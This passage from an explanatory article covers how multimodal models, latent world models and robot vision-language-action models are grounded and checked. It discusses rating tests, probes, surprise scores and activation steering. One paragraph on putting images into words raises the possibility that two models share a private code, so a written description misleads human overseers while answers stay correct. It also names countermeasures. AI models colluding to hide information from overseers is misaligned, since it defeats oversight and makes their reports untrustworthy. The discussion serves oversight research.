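Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings, and artanh stretches differences between high correlations. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation for how easy something is to imagine rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, an increase of 1.26 in artanh $r$. The correlation for experience through the feet and legs rose from 0.38 to 0.58, an increase of 0.26 in artanh $r$.

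How strongly a dimension is connected with vision explained about 70% of the variation in these changes for the GPT models and 26% for the Google models. One would expect this if images helped, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their developers have published few details about the training.

The results for taste suggest that something besides images also contributed to GPT-4's improvement. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Images are unlikely to explain most of that improvement, because the ratings for taste and vision are almost unrelated.

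The models in this study are now several generations old, but newer ones also differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments, in which participants list properties of concepts, with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts. Using sparse autoencoders, it nevertheless found features related to the senses, internal states and social life in two Gemma 3 models. The models may therefore represent more of this information than they use when listing properties, although finding a feature doesn't show how much detail it carries.

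Other work suggests that models can improve on rating tests without more sensory data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning models on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved their performance. These ratings are people's judgements about sensory experience, not images or recordings. Better scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from sensory data.

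People can also learn about the senses through language. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes human concepts as coming from both language and direct experience.

Harnad still holds that language models have no sensorimotor grounding. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language at a large scale. These constraints would explain how a text-only model can rate a flower's smell fairly well, but they would not help it tell whether the flower in a particular photograph is wilting.

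### Grounded and readable are separate properties

Rating tests concern what a word means in general, but checking a model's answer usually means checking a claim about one scene. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the word "pneumothorax" could refer to a medical condition even in a report that a model wrote without being given an X-ray. But that report would have no connection to the patient. When inspecting a model, it is useful to call a representation grounded in an image if it carries information about what the image shows, and does so because the model processed that image.

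A representation can be grounded in this sense without being readable, and readable without being grounded:

| | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded in the image** | A visual token for a dog that a lens labels "dog" | A precise vector for a squiggle with no name |
| **Not grounded in the image** | A fluent X-ray report written without an X-ray | Latent reasoning vectors that hardly vary between images |

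The dog is the easiest case because we can compare the label with the photograph, and we can change the photograph to see whether the label changes too. Shahgir and colleagues' squiggles are harder because the vectors captured the shapes in detail, but the logit lens showed almost no sign of that detail.

In *CheXthought*, by contrast, the reports that models wrote without an X-ray were easy to read, but nothing in them came from a patient. Someone who judged representations by readability would accept these reports and dismiss the squiggle vectors as noise.

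LVR's latent reasoning vectors barely varied between images and had neither property to any useful degree. Unreadable vectors may therefore contain precise visual information or almost none, and only further tests can determine which.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their blog post that training may lead a model to track features of the world that correspond to no human concept. A lens would still return the nearest available word, which would be misleading even if the vector reliably tracked something real.

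### What grounding gives a checker

Grounding lets someone checking a model's claim compare it with something outside the model. If the model says that a dog in a photograph is brown, they can look at the dog's coat in the photograph. If the photograph may be misleading, for instance because of coloured lighting, they can look for another photograph of the dog or try to examine the dog directly.

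The same connection helps when the representation has no name. A researcher can change the dog's coat in the photograph from brown to black and measure how the vector changes, without having to describe the vector in words. Repeating this with different dogs and backgrounds would show whether part of the vector reliably changes with coat colour.

A grounded representation may still be inaccurate. If a visual token represents a red traffic light as green, it is wrong because it is about that light, whereas a vector that was about nothing couldn't be wrong in this way. Once checkers know what a representation is about, they can ask whether it is accurate, but they still have to compare it with the object itself to find out.

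The model may also make little use of a grounded representation, as with the directions that de Senneville and colleagues' probe used to name objects.

Sensory grounding can make a model's answers easier to check, because a photograph gives people an independent record to compare with the answer. It can also make the model's internal representations harder to read, since its vectors then encode shades, angles and textures that have no convenient names.

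### Putting everything into words

One response is to make models describe what they see in words before they reason about it. This should make oversight easier, but it discards sensory detail. An uncompressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes up about 1.2 million bits. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most about 1,700 bits. Much of the pixel data is redundant or irrelevant to any one question, but the description will also leave out details that matter for some questions.

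A written description of an image provides more oversight when the model can't also use the image to answer. In a strict design, one model describes a photograph and a second model answers using only the question and the description. A reader can then see everything the second model received about the photograph. If the description doesn't mention a dog's collar, the second model can only guess about it.

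In a looser design, such as CapImagine, the model writes descriptions but can still attend to the image, so an omission from the text does less harm. But the answer can also depend on something the model never wrote down. CapImagine, for example, kept most of its accuracy when placeholders replaced its descriptions.

Critics can argue that reasoning about images in words often loses little. CapImagine, which reasons in words, was more accurate than Monet, which reasons in vectors. A description written for a particular question can also include details that a general caption would omit, such as the angle of an arrow. More is lost with shapes that have no names, such as the squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B matched these more accurately after learning to compare them directly than after learning names for them.

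Another criticism is that words may provide less oversight than they seem to. The strict design shows what the second model received, but not whether the description fits the photograph. The two models could also share a private code, like the verbaliser and reconstructor that both swap red and green. They would then answer correctly even though the description misled the reader. Developers could reduce this risk by training the two models separately, or by testing whether an unrelated model gives the same answers from the same descriptions.

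Supporters can reply that even imperfect text, such as written reasoning, can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. This argument is strongest when the important facts are easy to put into words and a reader can check them against the image.

A finding such as "air at the top of the left lung" gives a radiologist a definite place to look. But if a model has to match a paint sample to a wall, a written description would lose the small differences it needs, because similar shades would share a name. Measuring both colours would be a better check than reading about them.

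## Predictive models and robots checked against later observations

Some multimodal systems output a prediction about the future or a movement instead of text. For example, a robot might predict where a cup will stop after a push, and then push it. A camera can record where the cup stops, so nobody has to supply the correct answer by hand. Checking the prediction is harder when it is a vector that people can't read.

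### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A latent world model predicts the representation of a hidden or future part of a video, not its pixels. Well-known examples are V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2, both from Meta. During training, software hides blocks of each video, and the model predicts what the encoder would produce for them. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the loss, which in simplified notation is

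$$\text{loss} = \big\lVert\, p\big(f(V_{\text{visible}})\big) - \bar f(V_{\text{hidden}}) \,\big\rVert_1$$

The encoder $f$ turns the visible part into vectors, and the predictor $p$ uses them to estimate the vectors of the hidden part. A second encoder, $\bar f$, produces the target vectors. Its parameters are a slowly updated average of those of $f$. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and target vectors.

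This design lets the encoder leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. But it also allows a useless solution called representation collapse. If the encoder gave every video the vector $(1, 2)$, the predictor could always output $(1, 2)$ and the loss would be zero.

The slow average in V-JEPA helps to prevent collapse, although theorists do not fully understand why. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead add a second term to the loss, which projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes the model if the results do not follow a bell curve. Collapse makes the vectors identical, so they have no spread in any direction and the penalty is high. When Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this term in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the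 model succeeded less often on every task.

A low prediction error is not enough to show that a model predicts anything useful. People also can't always view the predictions. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that they can view the output of a model that generates pixels, but V-JEPA's predictions are vectors. Researchers can compare a predicted vector with the one the encoder computes from the real video, but both come from the same model.

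### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Researchers adapted this violation-of-expectation test for video models, using prediction error in place of looking time. They call this error surprise, although it is only a distance between vectors. For a pair of videos that differ in one event, the score is

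$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where $E$ is the average prediction error over a video. In one video, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out on the other side, while in the other it never reappears. The model passes if $S$ is positive.

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of video pairs, each pair containing one physically impossible video, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without training for this task, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two vision-language models of the time and a model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks.

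The untrained networks are an important control because some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. On GRASP's videos about whether an object has support, untrained networks averaged 58.4%, and a smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 98.1%. That version showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video context that worked best for each property, so these are best-case results.

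*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, with more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. V-JEPA's accuracy was 53.75%, compared with 98.3% on the original IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5% and people 96.4%.

### What else raises the prediction error

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a simulator to separate physical validity from the movement itself. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling:

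| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Opening** | Impossible | Possible |

In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the ball that stopped. This was the right result over an opening but the wrong one over a platform. A test that used only openings would have suggested that the model had learned about support.

Hristov and colleagues also set a single error threshold for calling a video impossible, as someone might for a safety alarm. This threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. Accuracy was 80.7% when the ball was over an opening and 27.1% when it was over a platform.

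Appearance also affects the prediction error. For DINO-WM, which predicts the results of actions, changing the colour raised the error about 16 times as much as a wrong action that altered the picture by a similar amount. In another test, repeating a single frame of a video usually raised V-JEPA 2's error, although a still picture should be easy to predict.

Averaging over the whole video can also hide where the error comes from. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated the error for those patches alone. For one small V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by infants, they compared the two methods on 150 pairs:

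| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole video** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole video** | 24 | 60 |

Early in training, the two methods disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%), and each was right less than half the time. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right over the whole video, 19 showed no increase in error where the violation happened, so something else in the video produced the correct result. By the end of training, the methods agreed on about 89% of pairs.

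### Probing for position, velocity and contact

Researchers can also train probes to read physical quantities from a world model's vectors. Simulated videos are convenient for this because the simulator records each object's position and velocity and whether two objects are touching. These records serve as exact labels for training the probe, which photographs rarely provide.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied probes to V-JEPA 2 as it processed videos of a rolling ball. The probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos, with an accuracy of roughly 85% to 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so a test that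 uses only the model's final vectors may miss some of what the model has encoded.

The model encoded the ball's direction of motion across dozens of dimensions, so it does not seem to store motion as a physics program would, with one number for each quantity. The vector directions that encoded motion were almost unrelated to those that separated possible from impossible events, so the model may not use the ball's direction of motion to judge what can happen next.

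Some quantities are missing from the input. Without a clue such as motion blur, a photograph of a ball looks the same whether the ball is moving left or right, so no probe can recover the direction from that frame alone. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) uses pairs of states that differ only in the sign of the velocity to test models that encode each frame separately.

### Small errors in the vector and large errors in the world

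Suppose a model represents a table by two numbers, the brightness of the room times 10 and the cup's position in centimetres divided by 10. If the brightness is 0.5 and the cup is at 30 cm, the true vector is $(5, 3)$. Two predictions go wrong in different ways:

| Prediction | Vector | Squared error | Error in the cup's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right brightness, cup at 20 cm | $(5, 2)$ | 1 | 10 cm |
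| Brightness 0.3, cup at 30 cm | $(3, 3)$ | 4 | 0 cm |

The prediction with the smaller error in the vector puts the cup in the wrong place. The encoder's scaling determines how much a centimetre of displacement adds to the error, and the training loss does not set that scaling.

Min and colleagues measured the consequences for planning. A robot can plan with a world model by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one whose predicted vector lies closest to the vector of a goal picture. The researchers restarted a simulator from the same state and tried 300 action sequences for each start. They then compared the model's ranking of the sequences with the actual distances from the goal, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For LeWorldModel, the results were:

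| Task | Ranking by predicted outcome | Ranking by the encoding of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a two-jointed arm | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Pushing a block | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The second column of results shows how well the model would rank the actions if its predictions were perfect. Prediction errors cause most of the loss for the two-jointed arm. For the cube, perfect predictions would not help, because the distance between vectors is almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its goal.

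The largest part of the error may also matter least, because a model that mispredicts the results of all 300 sequences in the same way can still choose the best one. Min and colleagues studied four other models on four tasks and separated this shared error from errors in the predicted differences between actions. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared error.

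Planning can make the problem worse, because a planner searches for the action with the lowest predicted distance from the goal. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that this search tends to find actions for which the model underestimates this distance. A model that is accurate on ordinary actions may therefore be much less accurate on the one the planner picks.

### Robots that take instructions

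A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket" into motor commands. Developers usually build one by further training a VLM to imitate recorded demonstrations. In some designs, including the widely studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a separate network called the action expert produces the motor commands.

The $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert starts with random numbers $x_0$ and gradually turns them into a sequence of commands. If $x_1$ is the demonstrated movement and $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ is a point part of the way there, the loss is

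$$\text{loss} = \big\lVert v(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the model's output and $o$ contains the information from the images and the instruction. The loss rewards movements like those in the demonstration, whatever the model used to produce them. If a scene with soup and a basket always came with the same instruction, the model could do well without reading it.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how much the wording of an instruction affects $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that was not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then patched activations from the original run into the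 altered one and measured how the loss changed.

Reversing the directions in an instruction or removing the instruction strongly affected both models, but naming an absent object affected them much less. For GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This suggests that which object the instruction names has little influence on the models, at least in these scenes.

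Most of the measurements estimated the effect of copying activations from a slope, using a straight-line approximation like the one DaP uses. Wulff and Cangelosi checked these estimates by copying the activations in some layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for $\pi_{0.5}$. For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Conclusions about which layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ process the instruction are therefore uncertain.

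The experiment shows that the instruction influences the predicted movement, but not that the models understand the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi always scored the output against the original demonstration. If "left" became "right", a model that correctly turned right and one that moved at random could both score badly. Letting the robot carry out the new instruction would distinguish the two models.

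### Whether the scene decides the movement

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, had the models carry out tasks, mostly in simulation. With an empty instruction, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it did not. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 96% of the time on the clearer tasks with an empty instruction. When the instruction told $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

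Probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs, so the models had encoded the instructions even though they often did not follow them. How much they relied on the words depended on both the model and the scene.

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations from $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert during one task and inserted them while the model was processing the scene for another. The robot followed the movement of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. With SmolVLA, a smaller model that connects its language and action parts differently, the robot followed the recorded task's movement only 52.1% of the time.

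The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm. The inserted activations made it perform the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, even when nothing was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The first conclusion follows from the experiment, but the second is less certain. A model that correctly located the object from the camera image would also store its coordinates at some point, and replaying those activations would also send the arm to the old position. Without the inserted activations, the arm did go to the object's new position.

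### Steering a robot through its neurons

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for internal features that people could use to control a robot. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. The researchers labelled each vector with the nearest vocabulary tokens, much as the logit lens does, and grouped neurons whose labels were related to words such as "slow" or "up". They then set the activity of a whole group to a fixed value while the model ran.

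In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move 27.7% farther on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by another model, $\pi_0$-FAST, the "low" neurons made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table. The "high" neurons had little effect, and so did the "fast" ones in a separate speed test. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

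The speed test on the real robot was weaker evidence than the height test because the arm carried out only the unsteered commands. The researchers compared the commands that each steered model would have given. Small changes in speed can add up once a robot acts on them, since each movement changes the next camera image.

### Measuring where the cup stops

Suppose a robot predicts how far a cup will slide after each push, and an overhead camera measures how far it does. The software logs the difference together with the surface:

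| Push | Surface | Predicted | Measured | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wood | 20 cm | 23 cm | +3 cm |
| 2 | Wood | 15 cm | 17 cm | +2 cm |
| 3 | Wood | 25 cm | 29 cm | +4 cm |
| 4 | Cloth | 20 cm | 12 cm | −8 cm |

The four differences average only 0.25 cm, although every prediction was off by at least 2 cm. Sorting the log by surface is more useful. On wood, the cup slides about 3 cm farther than predicted, so adding 3 cm would bring all three predictions to within 1 cm. On cloth, the same correction would increase the error from 8 cm to 11 cm.

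If the robot uses a latent world model, the prediction is a vector, and a probe has to convert it to centimetres. An error may come from the prediction or from the probe. Applying the probe to the encoding of the final camera image helps show which. If the probe returns 23 cm for the first push, it works on real images, and the error probably came from the prediction.

The log is good evidence about pushes like those it records, because the measurement does not depend on the model's representations. Later observations also help the robot act. LeWorldModel carries out only the first few planned actions, then takes a new picture and plans again, which keeps small errors from building up.

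As with rare anatomies in the hospital's sample, the log will probably miss rare events, such as a wet patch that makes the cup slide off the table. Some trials, such as pushing a cup of boiling water towards a person, are too dangerous to run. The robot also records only the pushes it chooses. If it wrongly predicts that a gentle push will knock the cup over, it may avoid that push and never discover the mistake.

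A correct prediction also has more than one possible explanation. The robot may have estimated the friction from the look of the surface, or it may have learned that cups on this table usually slide about 20 cm. Changing the surface but not the push would help distinguish these explanations.

### Testing in simulation

A simulator can run the dangerous trials and restart from exactly the same state to try the pushes that the robot avoided. It is also much cheaper. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 trials, nearly all of them in simulation.

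The results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. A cup that starts at speed $v$ on a level surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, the cup slides about 20 cm if $\mu$ is 0.25 and about 25 cm if $\mu$ is 0.20. If the simulator uses the first value and the real table has the second, a model that predicts the simulation perfectly will be wrong by 5 cm on the table.

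Simulated robots can also succeed in ways that real ones could not. In an early version of one *Frozen in a Frame* test, the robot had to stop at a goal, which should have required information about its velocity. A planner without that information still passed because the simulator allowed an unrealistically large correction. The researchers then limited the size of the actions.

The robot experiments above give only a rough idea of how well simulated results carry over to real robots. Inserted activations controlled $\pi_{0.5}$ both in simulation and on the real arm, but the tasks differed, and on the real arm the researchers also reused the random numbers from the recorded run. Häon and colleagues used different models in the two settings. A more direct test would run the same model on the same tasks in both settings.

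Engineers can use safe trials to improve the simulator. For example, they could push a real cup slowly, adjust the simulated friction until the simulated cup moves as far as the real one, and then simulate faster pushes. This works as long as the cup behaves the same way at higher speeds. A cup that slides when pushed slowly may tip over when pushed hard, and the slow pushes would not test whether the simulator predicts tipping correctly.
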